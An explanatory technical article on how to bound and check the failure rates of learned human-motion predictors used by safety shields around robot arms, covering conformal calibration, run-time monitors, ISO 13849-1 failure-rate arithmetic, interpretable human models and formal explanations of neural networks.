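For their main evaluation, Thumm and colleagues used Human3.6M recordings from two cameras. YOLO26, the network that locates the joints in each image, also outputs a covariance matrix for each joint, which describes how large the error may be in each direction. The software triangulates each joint's position in space from the two images and uses the covariance matrices to calculate the uncertainty of that position.

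The motion network takes these uncertainties as inputs along with the poses, and outputs a new covariance matrix for each joint it predicts. Training gives more weight to joints whose positions are unusually uncertain, for example because something hides them from a camera. Such cases are rare in the recordings but matter greatly for safety.

A covariance matrix describes an ellipsoid, but spheres are quicker for the shield to check. The software therefore takes s, the predicted standard deviation along the ellipsoid's longest axis, and draws a sphere with radius

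r = α × s.

The conformal rank rule gives a separate factor α for each of the 13 joints at each of the 10 frames. If the errors followed a normal distribution with exactly the predicted covariance, α would be about 4.6 for 99.99% coverage.

The shield joins the spheres of neighbouring joints into capsules and adds the thickness of the body part. Forecasts are 40 milliseconds apart, so the shield expands each sphere between them at 2 metres per second, by up to 8 centimetres. If the arm can stop within the 0.4 seconds of the forecast, the pipeline still relies on the speed limit for the human body, but only for 40 milliseconds at a time.

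### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The spheres have their stated coverage only if new movements are exchangeable with the calibration recordings. With an out-of-distribution input, the forecast error can grow faster than the network's uncertainty estimate, making the sphere too small. The pipeline therefore has two run-time monitors, one for the camera image and one for the sequence of poses.

Both monitors use a method called the sketched Lanczos uncertainty score. It measures how strongly the network's output would react to small changes in its weights, counting only changes that make little difference on the training data. A high score means that such changes would strongly affect the output for a new input, so training has done little to determine that output. Thumm and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 10% of familiar inputs would also score above them.

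These false alarms would stop the arm constantly if the software simply discarded every flagged pose, because the motion network needs 50 poses in a row. Even if the monitor flagged only 5% of images, independently of each other, the chance of at least one flag among 50 would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92.3%.

The software instead replaces a flagged pose with the position that the last accepted forecast gave for that moment. It accepts a new forecast only if the sequence of poses looks familiar and the latest three poses came from real images. Otherwise it keeps using the old forecast, which gets one frame shorter with each new frame. After ten frames the forecast runs out, and the shield has no region against which to approve a new motion.

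On the Human3.6M test recordings, requiring only three real poses instead of 50 reduced the share of unusable pose sequences from 16.6% to 12.6%, a 24% reduction, while the average forecast error rose by 1.9%. Thumm and colleagues describe the reduction as fewer interruptions "in real-world operation", but they measured it only on these recordings. Even with this change, the pipeline produced a valid new forecast at only 75% of time steps.

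Reusing a forecast also weakens the safety guarantee. The calibration did not include reused forecasts, so their spheres have no guaranteed coverage, and the arm relies on them precisely when something unusual has appeared. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that an old forecast is still more likely to resemble the calibration data than a forecast from an unfamiliar image, which seems reasonable for a few frames.

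Given one familiar and one unfamiliar input, the image monitor scored the unfamiliar one higher 99.8% of the time, and the pose monitor did so 98.6% of the time. The unfamiliar images were pictures of tigers, and the unfamiliar movements were ordinary movements with their frames shuffled. A worker in a bulky winter coat would be a harder and more relevant test.

The monitors were much less useful for finding wrong forecasts. At least one joint left its sphere in 436 forecasts, and filtering out flagged inputs removed two of them. Discarding a random tenth of all inputs would have removed about 44. The 434 failures that the filter missed apparently came from inputs that looked ordinary, as one would expect if a person moves normally and then does something surprising.

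The image monitor examines only one of the two camera images, so it can miss a problem that affects the other. Monitoring is also slow, taking about 45 of the 66 milliseconds that a complete forecast typically needs. A new image arrives every 40 milliseconds, so the computer has to skip some unless it works on several at once.

### Deriving the hourly rate

Each time the shield checks a motion, the probability of a dangerous failure D (contact during an approved motion) is P(F) × P(D | F), where F is a prediction failure. The hourly rate is therefore

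PFH_D = N × P(F) × P(D | F),

where N is the number of checks per hour. With one check every 4 milliseconds, N is 3,600 / 0.004 = 900,000. The multiplication is valid even if failures come in clusters, because it gives an expected number. It may overstate the number of separate accidents, since the shield uses each forecast for about ten checks and a single contact can count more than once.

To estimate P(F), Thumm and colleagues ran the pipeline on recordings of one actor and counted the forecasts in which any of the 130 spheres missed its joint. Successive forecasts share 49 of their 50 input poses, so one sudden movement can make many of them fail. The team therefore reduced the sample size according to how long failures tend to persist. If 20 neighbouring forecasts carried only as much information as one independent forecast, for example, they would divide the sample size by 20. They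 used the reduced sample size to calculate an upper confidence limit on P(F).

To estimate P(D | F), they placed the failed forecasts at random positions and orientations around a simulated arm performing a pick-and-place task. Over 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements, about 600 million for each failed forecast, the arm made contact four times after the shield had approved its motion.

Four contacts are too few to use as they stand, since the true average could be considerably higher. The overall confidence of 99.999% allows each of the two limits a chance of about one in 200,000 of being too low. If the expected number of contacts were 21.5, the chance of seeing four or fewer would be one in 200,000, so the upper limit is

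P(D | F) ≤ 21.5 / (2.65 × 10¹¹) = 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹.

The paper prints 1.3% for P(F), without stating whether this is the observed share of failures or its upper limit. Multiplying everything gives

900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ = 9.5 × 10⁻⁷,

which is the published result. The 1.3% must therefore already be the upper limit. If it were the observed share, the limit would be higher than 1.3% and the result higher than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. Using the four observed contacts instead of 21.5 would give only 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

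### What calibration buys

The table compares four ways of drawing the regions. The single-threshold version calibrates on the largest error in each forecast, so that its coverage applies to all 130 spheres jointly. The uncalibrated version uses the factor of 4.6 from the normal distribution.

| Method | Median volume (cubic metres) | Upper limit on P(F) | Simulated contacts | Upper limit on PFH_D |
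|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 2 m/s | 0.686 | 0.29% | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Calibrated, 130 thresholds | 0.090 | 1.3% | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Calibrated, one threshold | 0.413 | 0.046% | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Uncalibrated | 0.011 | 18% | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The published formula reproduces the one-threshold result, but for the speed limit it gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ instead of the printed 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Both values are within level d, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison much.

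Thumm and colleagues emphasise that their spheres have 7.6 times less volume than those based on the speed limit. The median radius roughly halves, from 55 to 28 centimetres. That is still a large gain at a bench, where 27 centimetres can determine whether the arm may pass a worker's hand.

The uncalibrated spheres have a median radius of 14 centimetres and miss 0.68% of joint positions instead of the intended 0.01%. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1.6 × 10⁻² per hour, so the arm could have a dangerous failure about every 60 hours. Calibration doubles the median radius and lowers this bound by a factor of about 17,000. This is strong evidence against trusting a network's own estimate of its uncertainty.

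The version with one threshold has a failure rate in the range of level e, and its median sphere is still smaller than the one based on the speed limit. But one in twenty of its spheres has a radius of more than 1.15 metres, compared with 0.92 metres under the speed limit, so the arm would sometimes have to stop for a worker on the far side of the bench. This version might be the better choice for a task where such stops are rare.

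### A margin of 5%

The result of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ is 5% below the limit of level d. One more contact among the 265 billion placements would have raised it to about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, just over the limit. More simulation could widen the margin. With ten times as many placements and 40 contacts, the same calculation would give about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. But the extra placements would reuse the same 436 failures, so they would add no information about how people move.

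The result also depends on how long the person is in the arm's path. In the simulation, someone is always within 10 metres of the robot but in its path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk grows in proportion to this time, 2.5 minutes an hour would exceed the limit. A worker who shares a bench with the arm might be in its path for 23 minutes an hour, which would give a failure rate of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, in level b. For someone who occasionally walks past, 2.3 minutes could be too high.

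A complete safety function includes the cameras, the computer and the brakes as well as the forecast. Under ISO 13849-1, engineers normally add the failure rates of the parts. If wrong forecasts account for 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, only 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ remains for all the hardware. A single hardware part at the best end of level d, with 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, would push the total over the limit.

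The figure would also fail to meet the limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ for robots whose built-in safety functions lack category 3. Thumm and colleagues call their bound "necessary but not sufficient" for level d. Their pipeline has a single channel, so if the computer fails, no independent system takes over. The two cameras don't provide redundancy either, because triangulation needs both. The standard also requires protection against faults that disable several parts at once and against mistakes in design and software. A test on recorded movements can't demonstrate such protection.

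### Whose movements the confidence covers

Thumm and colleagues trained the networks on five actors from Human3.6M, calibrated the spheres on half of the recordings of a sixth actor, and tested the pipeline on a seventh. The 99.999% confidence therefore applies to the estimated failure rate for the seventh actor, doing these tasks at these simulated positions. It doesn't account for differences between people.

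If one randomly chosen person passes a test, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of people would pass. The spheres missed 0.016% of the test actor's joint positions, although the calibration aimed for at most 0.01%. This excess may reflect differences between people. Another person's joints could fall outside the spheres more often, or equally often but with the hand much further out.

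That second possibility matters for P(D | F). Thumm and colleagues note that their limit on this probability doesn't require the recorded movements to be independent, because the placements are random. This is correct for the failures they replayed, but those failures may come from very few sudden movements. One such movement can cause up to ten forecasts in a row to fail, and the test set contains two interleaved copies of each recording, so the 436 failures could come from as few as 22 movements. Replaying each failure 600 million times shows precisely how dangerous those particular movements are, but another worker's movements could be more or less dangerous.

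The test also left out movements faster than 2 metres per second, even for the learned method. These are probably among the hardest to predict. Level d would be lost if the limit on P(F) rose from 1.3% to 1.4%, which would not take many more failures.

Random placement also treats prediction failures as unrelated to the arm. The actors in the recordings had no robot beside them. At a real bench, the arm's approach may startle the worker, so failures could be most frequent when the arm is close. The simulation can't show this connection because it assigns the positions afterwards.

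The trials on a real robot don't fill these gaps. The team used a depth camera instead of the two cameras in the recordings, so the measurement errors were different. The published failure rate doesn't apply to that set-up, even though the arm always stopped in time.

### What field data could add

The most direct evidence would be hours of real operation. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the arms would have to run for about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand arms working 2,000 hours a year would need 18 months. This may be practical for a manufacturer with many robots already in use, but it is not practical as a condition for installing the first one.

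Prediction failures are far more common than contacts, so engineers can measure them much sooner. The new pipeline can make forecasts without controlling anything while the arm works under an established safety system. A fraction of a second after each forecast, the software can check whether each joint was inside its sphere. The engineers could then replay each failure with the arm in its actual position, and with slightly earlier or later timing, instead of placing the person at random. This would replace the assumed 2.3 minutes with the actual time spent near the arm and show whether failures are more frequent when the arm approaches.

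The number of workers matters more than the hours per worker. If the failure rate stayed below an acceptable limit for each of 299 randomly chosen workers, engineers could be 95% confident that it would for at least 99% of similar workers. Engineers would have to record each worker long enough to measure that rate, and the recordings should include the fast movements, visits from colleagues and reused forecasts that the published test left out. Thumm and colleagues plan to evaluate the failure rate on a larger and more varied set of movements.

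The cameras that feed the pipeline can't provide all of this evidence. If the arm hides the worker's wrist and the pose network places it 20 centimetres from its true position, later camera poses may contain the same error, and a wrong prediction would then be counted as a success. At least part of the data therefore needs an independent measurement, such as motion capture or additional cameras at other angles.

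According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 already lets engineers estimate how long a part lasts from reliable field data on identical components in similar applications, if the manufacturer gives no figure and the standard's other methods don't apply. A similar rule for learned human models would have to define what makes an application similar. For a relay, similarity depends mostly on load and environment, but for a motion predictor it would also depend on the people, their tasks and the speed of the robot arm beside them.

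## Interpretable models of people that can be checked

Field data can show how often a motion predictor is wrong, but not why. If the bench network starts missing workers' hands after a change of shift, the engineers can search its weights without finding one that represents the assumption that people reach with the right hand. An interpretable model has states and parameters whose meaning a person can inspect and dispute. Some are also small enough to use directly in a proof or a probability calculation, which is rarely possible with a large network.

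### The noisily rational person

Economists and cognitive scientists often model a person as someone who pursues a goal but makes mistakes. In the noisily rational model, the probability of an action u is

P(u) = e^(b Q(u)) / Σ e^(b Q(u′)),

where Q(u) is the value of the action for reaching the goal and the sum runs over all the actions available. The number b controls how reliably the person picks the best action. At b = 0 every action is equally likely, and as b grows, the best action becomes almost certain.

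*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this model to a small drone flying through a room where a woman is walking. The value of a step is minus the length of the shortest path that begins with that step and ends at her goal. An engineer can therefore check the model's assumptions by looking at a floor plan.

Researchers usually call b the rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as the robot's confidence in its model. If the woman walks around a coffee spill that the drone can't detect, she is acting sensibly, but her path doesn't fit the model. The drone should then lower b, which spreads its forecast over more of the room.

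Suppose she is 10 metres from a door, and the robot considers only two actions, a one-metre step forward or a one-metre step to the left. The path to the door is about 1 metre longer if she steps left first, so

P(forward) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b)).

The robot initially treats b = 0.05 and b = 10 as equally probable. A forward step has a probability of 51% under the low value and 99.995% under the high value, so the combined forecast is 76%.

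Then she steps left. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value of b by the probability of a left step under that value, which was 49% for the low value and 0.005% for the high one. The low value therefore now has a probability of 99.99%, and the predicted probability that her next step will be forward drops to 51%. The change is much greater over several steps, because five forward steps in a row have a probability of 99.98% under the high value and 3.5% under the low one.

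Confidence returns much more slowly than it disappears. Each forward step only about doubles the odds of the high value of b, so the woman has to take 14 in a row before the two values are equally probable again. Fisac and colleagues shorten this recovery by letting the probabilities drift back towards equality between observations, so old surprises count for less. They also use about ten values of b instead of two. If the woman might be heading for any of several known places, the robot can update its estimates of b and of her destination together.

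### A drone among walking people

The drone's planner uses the forecast to calculate the risk of a collision at each moment of a planned flight. The real drone strays from its plan because of wind and inertia, but control theory gives a worst-case limit on how far. The team enlarges the collision zone around the drone by this limit. The probability of a collision at any one moment is therefore at most the probability that the woman is inside the enlarged zone. The planner rejects any point where this upper bound exceeds 1%.

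The guarantee is weaker for a whole flight. The planner uses the risk at the most dangerous moment as the risk of the entire plan, but the true risk can't be lower than that and may be higher. If ten moments each have a risk of 0.9%, the planner calculates 0.9%, but the true risk could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and argue that the drone compensates by replanning constantly, which is plausible but isn't part of the proof. The probabilities also come from the human model, which assumes that the woman ignores the drone.

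For the main tests, 16 people made 48 walks in three settings, and the team replayed the recordings around a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive method with drones that always used b = 0.05 or b = 10:

- When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew, all three versions did about equally well.
- When people walked around the coffee spill, the adaptive drone kept further away from them than the other two did, and also reached its goal sooner.
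- When people headed for a place the drone didn't know about, the distances were similar, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

In the second setting, the drone with b = 0.05 came closer to people than the adaptive one did, which is odd because low confidence should make it more cautious. This may be because the drone flies at only 0.25 metres per second, a quarter of walking speed, so a long detour could keep it in people's way for longer.

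Engineers can also analyse how the robot's estimate changes. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) treats the estimate as part of the system's state, alongside the person's position. The person's actions change both, so the methods that compute worst-case reachable sets for movement can also compute which estimates the robot could reach. In the two-action example, four forward steps raise the probability of b = 10 from 50% to 94%. Engineers would know in advance that a woman heading for a table near the door could make the robot this confident before she turned away.

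### Tired patients in a hospital corridor

The noisily rational model describes where people go, but not how their condition changes on the way. A group at the Politecnico di Milano models these changes with stochastic hybrid automata. An automaton has named states, such as walking and resting, and rules for moving between them. In a hybrid automaton, equations describe how quantities such as fatigue change within each state. A stochastic hybrid automaton also includes random choices.

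In Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, a robot leads a patient along a hospital corridor. Fatigue F runs from 0 (fully rested) to 1 (exhausted) and follows the formulas

walking: F = 1 − e^(−λt), resting: F = e^(−μt).

With λ and μ both set to 0.005 per second, the patient takes about 15 minutes to become exhausted or to recover. Separate automata describe the robot and its battery. The team calculated the probability that the patient passes out within a given time while the robot is moving. The probability was negligible for the first five minutes and rose above 90% after two hours.

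The figure is high mostly because the robot in this model starts and stops at random, without regard to the patient. Lestingi and colleagues suggest having the robot stop when the patient becomes too tired, which it could estimate from how far the patient has fallen behind.

A reader can check these formulas with a calculator. For example, when a rested patient starts walking, F approaches 1 but never reaches it. After 15 minutes F is 0.989, so the time to exhaustion is the time to reach about 99%. This flaw is small, but a similar one in a large network would be very hard to notice.

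In *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior*, Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi use a richer automaton, in which fatigue and recovery rates vary randomly around an average. When the robot's controller tells people to stop, they obey with a certain probability and otherwise keep walking. They may also stop without an instruction, depending on a coin toss that the team calls "free will".

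### Checking by simulation

The designers of a hospital robot may want to know the probability that it finishes its mission within a time limit τ. The Milan group writes this as

P(◇≤τ success),

where the diamond means "eventually", here within τ. Exact calculation is difficult for a model that combines curved equations, random choices and several people. Statistical model checking instead simulates the model many times, counts how many runs satisfy the requirement, and calculates a confidence interval for the true probability. The program stops when the interval extends no more than 5 percentage points on either side, which takes about 400 runs.

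Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs. An interval of half a percentage point on either side would need about 40,000 runs, and the slowest calculation in the Milan experiments, which took 92 minutes, would then take about six days. Rare events are harder still to estimate, because 400 runs without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.75% of runs fail. The method therefore suits questions such as whether a patient will reach the examination room on time, but is impractical for checking the failure rates that machinery standards require.

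### Learning an automaton from behaviour

Designers rarely know everything that people will do around a robot, so the Milan group's program, L*_SHA, learns an automaton from recorded sequences of actions and fatigue. It starts with a simple automaton and compares it with the recordings. After each sequence, it finds the equation that best fits the change in fatigue and checks whether the rate matches that of an existing state. For example, people's fatigue falls both when they sit and when they stand still, but it falls faster when they sit, so the program adds sitting as a separate state. If there are too few recordings to decide, it waits for more. It finishes when the automaton is consistent with every recording.

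Lestingi and colleagues trained it on 5,407 recordings of about 340 seconds each, roughly 511 hours in total. Learning took 37 minutes and produced an automaton with ten states instead of two, including running, carrying a load and walking in an uncomfortable environment. The people in the recordings were automated figures in a simulator, so the automaton describes behaviour the team programmed into them.

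The table compares the estimated probability of finishing on time with the observed share of successful runs for the longest time limit in each scenario. The original automaton has only two states, standing and walking.

| Scenario | Time limit (seconds) | Original automaton | Learned automaton | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and patient, used for learning | 340 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
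| Doctor and patient, second scenario | 600 | 95.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Doctor and patient, third scenario | 580 | 95.0% | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Two doctors and two patients | 1,500 | 93.7% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Two robots, first doctor gets the medical kit | 1,200 | 95.0% | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| Two robots, second doctor gets the medical kit | 1,200 | 91.2% | 81.3% | 80.0% |

The original automaton's estimates were too optimistic in every scenario, by between 6 and 21 percentage points. It left out tiring activities such as carrying a load, so it underestimated how often people would need to rest. The learned automaton's estimates were all within 6 points of the observed rate. Each of the five test scenarios had about 100 runs, so the observed rates are uncertain by roughly 8 points, and a closer match would be little evidence of a more accurate model.

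The behaviour was "observed" only in a loose sense, because no patient walked beside a robot in these tests. In three scenarios a real robot interacted with virtual people, and the scenarios with two robots were entirely simulated. The team made the virtual people more realistic by taking fatigue data from physical trials and having a real user choose their actions. They point out that hundreds of runs would put an unethical strain on people who are ill. The experiment therefore shows that the program can recover behaviour missing from the first automaton, but not that it would do so in a hospital.

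*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a paper on human cyber-physical systems, uses a learning program to build a finite-state driver model from a cognitive simulation of a driver. The program presents the simulated driver with situations, such as different time gaps to the car ahead, and records the responses. It can try rare and dangerous situations that recordings of real traffic may not contain. The resulting model is readable, but it describes the simulated driver, and real drivers may respond differently.

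### A network inside a checkable model

A robot can also use a network to perceive a person while a readable model describes everything else. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepDECS, a method that does this with a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Engineers first write a chain in which the controller always knows the true state. They then run the network on test data, count how often it gives each label to each true state, and add these error rates to the chain.

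Suppose an attentive driver becomes inattentive with a probability of 5% at each step of the chain. An alert restores the driver's attention by the next step with a probability of 80%, and without an alert the probability is 10%. If the car always recognises inattention and sounds an alert, the driver is inattentive for

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80) = 5.9%

of the time. Now suppose that tests show the network missing 15% of cases of inattention. The probability of recovering at each step is then 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 69.5%, and the driver is inattentive 6.7% of the time. If the requirement is at most 6%, the design that passed with perfect perception fails with the real network. The controller would need an additional measure, such as a louder alert.

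Like Calinescu's earlier work on driver alerts, DeepDECS uses a probabilistic model checker to search for such controllers. Among the candidates that meet the requirements, it keeps those that no other candidate beats on every objective. The team applied the method in simulation to driver attentiveness and to a mobile robot that must limit collisions.

The method can also check each input while the car is driving. One check tests whether the network's confidence is above a threshold, and another tests whether the label stays the same under small changes to the input, much as in SafeSCAD's verified regions. DeepDECS measures separate error rates for inputs that pass and fail these checks, so a controller can rely on the label when the input passes and act more cautiously when it fails. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse. They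 also prove that no controller using an imperfect network can meet some requirements that are achievable with perfect perception.

The guarantee applies to the Markov chain, which draws the network's errors independently at each step, but real errors can persist. Suppose the 15% of missed cases all come from drivers in sunglasses, whose inattention the network never detects. The measured error rate is the same, but these drivers never get an alert, so they are inattentive for 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or a third of the time. The calculated 6.7% would be far too low for them, and too low on average.

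The error rates also have to remain valid after the system goes into use. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which a network predicts whether another robot is on a collision course. In the original tests, the network missed 10 of 210 such cases, and the model checker calculated a 93.51% probability of completing a movement without a collision. In later data from a changed environment, the network missed 1,200 of 1,300. With the new error rates, the probability is 78.78%, below the required 90%.

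Even the lower figure may be too high. Fan and Wang kept the probability that an approaching robot is on a collision course at 25%, although such cases made up 52% of the new data. Outdated numbers like this are easy to notice in a readable chain.

Their remedy is to monitor the network's accuracy, retrain it when accuracy falls below 90%, and then calculate a new controller. They tested this in simulations of about 150,000 movements, starting with a network trained on deliberately unrepresentative data. With retraining, the robot was safe in 90.5% of movements in one experiment and 91.3% in the other. Without retraining, it was safe in 78.6% and 82.5%, slightly worse than a robot that guessed at random, which was less accurate but waited more often.

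The error rates of a driver-attention network would be much harder to measure in use than those of a network that detects whether another robot is on a collision course. The other robot's course soon becomes clear, but there is no such easy way to check whether a quiet driver was attentive.

### What readability costs in accuracy

*Human Motion Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a short study from 2026, found that a readable clustering method predicted movement more accurately than two deep networks, although engineers often expect readable models to be less accurate. The study tested them on recordings of people doing assembly work. The clustering method divides the recordings into gestures, sorts them into 100 clusters, and predicts that the current gesture will continue like the average of the closest ones. An engineer can plot every cluster and see what the movement looks like.

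Over about two seconds, the clustering method's average error per joint was 71.6 millimetres, compared with 100.8 for the network TransFusion and 111.3 for the network Graph-Mixer. The worst 5% of the clustering method's errors were at least 182 millimetres, compared with 251 for TransFusion and 344 for Graph-Mixer.

This result may not generalise. Assembly work is repetitive, which suits a method that matches each movement to an earlier one. The networks had to predict the next two seconds from only six frames, about a fifth of a second. Graph-Mixer had 20 rounds of training, while TransFusion had 500. The results table is also inconsistent. It gives the variance of the clustering errors as 2.14, but if 5% of the errors are below 7 millimetres and 5% are above 182, the variance must be more than 800.

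Two other studies from 2026 had differing results. The best network in Thumm and colleagues' comparison clearly beat the assumption that the person freezes, but in Stratton and colleagues' cramped room, a constant-velocity rule beat a transformer trained on pedestrians. Networks seem to have the advantage when there is plenty of training data from similar situations, but simple rules can be better in new ones. None of these studies tested a carefully designed interpretable model against a well-trained network on the same people and tasks, so it is still largely unknown how much performance is lost by using an interpretable model near robots.

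### Rudin's argument and the replies

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in her 2019 essay *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She objects to the common practice of building an opaque model and then using a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model always matched the original, nobody would need the original, so the explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which.

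She also denies that a model generally has to be opaque to be accurate, at least for data whose features have a clear meaning. Her main example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. A few rules based on age, sex and previous offences do this about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used. She argues that this is because many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. She therefore suggests that companies should not use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs as well.

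Rudin's argument fits driver monitoring better than motion prediction. The proportion of time that a driver's eyes are closed has an obvious meaning, and a short list of rules might work about as well as a network. Writing rules for 1,950 joint coordinates is harder. But Rudin argues that designers can also build interpretable structure into networks, for example by having them compare parts of an image with stored examples. The clustering method does something similar with whole gestures.

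Another reply is that simple types of model are not automatically readable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argued that a deep decision tree or a very long list of rules can be harder to understand than a small neural network. Readability may not help people catch mistakes either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments on predicting apartment prices and found that participants who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large errors. The researchers suggest the extra information overloaded these participants.

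Unlike courts, robots have other ways to limit the harm from a bad prediction, such as safety shields and conformal calibration. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest where safety depends directly on the human model, as when a car decides whether to hand control to its driver. For the arm at the bench, the main advantage of a readable model is that engineers can find out why predictions fail.

### Readable models that are wrong or too large

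Anyone could read the two-state automaton in the Milan experiments, but it was still wrong by up to 21 percentage points because it left out states such as carrying a load. Omissions like this are hard to notice because a reader sees only what the model includes. Similarly, an error about how hard people pull went unnoticed in Webster and colleagues' handover model until volunteers exposed it.

A readable rule can also prevent a robot from recognising what someone is doing. Bulanti, Carfi and Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine named actions with neural networks that predict the movement within each action. Rules state how actions may follow or overlap each other. For instance, reaching for an object must come before grasping it, and one hand can't do two things at once. In the strict version, any sequence that breaks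 a rule has zero probability, whatever the camera shows, so the robot couldn't recognise that a worker had caught a falling screw without first reaching for it in the usual way. Bulanti and colleagues also allow a softer version in which breaking a rule only makes a sequence less likely, which seems safer near a robot.

Each part of their model is readable, but the whole cannot be computed exactly because the number of possible arrangements of actions grows too fast. They therefore approximate the probabilities, updating them one step at a time. They have tested this only on simulated reaching movements with three joint angles.

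The Milan group's ten-state automaton is still easy to read, but a mission involves several people. Three people with ten states each can be in 1,000 combinations of states, before counting the robots, their batteries and each person's level of fatigue. In the scenarios with two robots, replacing the original automaton with the learned one increased the checking time for the longest missions from less than half an hour to about an hour and a half.

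The problem is worse for exhaustive model checking because the checker has to visit every combination. Webster and colleagues warn that making a formal model more realistic can cause a state-space explosion, in which there are too many combinations to check with the available time and memory. Engineers then have to leave details out again, and each omission adds an assumption about people that may be false.

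Some requirements need very little detail in the human model. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest looking for cases in which one simple model is enough for everyone. Their example is a driver-assistance system that recommends a break when the driver stares or the eyes stop moving, which are signs of sleepiness in nearly everybody. Such a model is small enough to check completely, though it doesn't predict what the driver will do next, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary suggestion to take a break.

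## Evidence that others can check: explanations, monitors, records and law

Engineers can study their own model whether or not it was designed to be readable. After an accident, outsiders such as the injured worker, a safety inspector and perhaps a court also need answers. Accountability means that they can establish what the robot predicted, why it acted, which assumption failed and who is responsible.

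Suppose the factory doubles the robot arm's speed. A worker then pulls back from a tray, her elbow swings out of its predicted sphere, and the robot breaks her elbow. The manufacturer has a proof about the safety shield and a coverage test for the spheres, but both concern the robot in general, and the inspector needs evidence about this movement.

### Explanations that come with a proof

A formal explanation is a set of inputs whose values provably fix a network's output, whatever values the other inputs take. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from single decisions to the series of decisions a robot makes.

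For a network N, a recorded input v and a set of inputs E, the condition is

for every x: if x_i = v_i for all i in E, then N(x) = N(v).

A verifier can check whether a set of inputs E explains the model's label with an ordinary query. The precondition fixes the inputs in E at their recorded values, and the forbidden output is any label other than the one the model gave. If the verifier returns UNSAT, E is an explanation.

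The full set of inputs is always an explanation, so only small sets are informative. An explanation is minimal if removing any one input breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer inputs. To find a minimal explanation, a program starts with all the inputs and releases them one by one, putting an input back if the verifier finds a counterexample. In the paper's toy example, three inputs all have the value 1. The first two together are a minimal explanation, but the third is enough on its own, so it is the minimum explanation.

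Bassan and colleagues work through a sequence of decisions in order, so the query doesn't need a copy of the network for every step. They also use the limits on how the robot's situation can change. For example, if an input can't change between two steps, fixing it at the first step also fixes it at the second.

They tested this on a simulated agent that moves around a grid and has eight inputs at each step. For sequences of up to 14 steps, finding a minimal explanation took about a second on average, compared with 304 seconds when the query contained all the copies. The explanations were also smaller, averaging 18 inputs instead of 33. A separate method found the minimum explanation in 99.7% of cases and took 39 seconds on average. Results were similar for the Turtlebot, which has nine inputs.

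Newer methods handle much larger inputs. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that releases many inputs at once. Two inputs that have no effect on the label separately can still change it together, so the program calculates the most that each input could contribute towards a different label, and releases a group only if the total is too small to change the label. If the current label leads by 1.0 and three inputs could contribute at most 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the program can release the first two together but not all three.

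For a network that recognises traffic signs, this method produced an explanation of 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds on average. VeriX+, the leading earlier method, took 185 seconds and produced one of 338 pixels. For one of the four networks, the new explanations were larger than those from VeriX+, at 333 pixels compared with 313, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. The team also produced what it believes are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image classifier.

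The larger scale comes with a weaker guarantee. In the 2023 work, the released inputs could take any value, whereas in the traffic-sign experiments each released pixel could change by only 0.01 (pixel values normally run from 0 to 1). *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also limits the changes to a small neighbourhood. At the bench, such an explanation might cover camera errors of a centimetre, but it would not show how the forecast would have changed if the worker had moved differently.

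**Saliency maps** are a more common way to explain a network. They score each input's importance, often by how strongly the output reacts to a small change in that input, but they come with no proof. These scores can be misleading, as the two-unit network from earlier, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), shows. Suppose the label is "reaching" whenever y is above 0.5. At x = 1.5 the output is 1 and small changes in x don't affect it, so x gets a score of zero. But x is the only input, and changing it to 0 changes the label. If x may vary from 0 to 2, a formal explanation has to include it.

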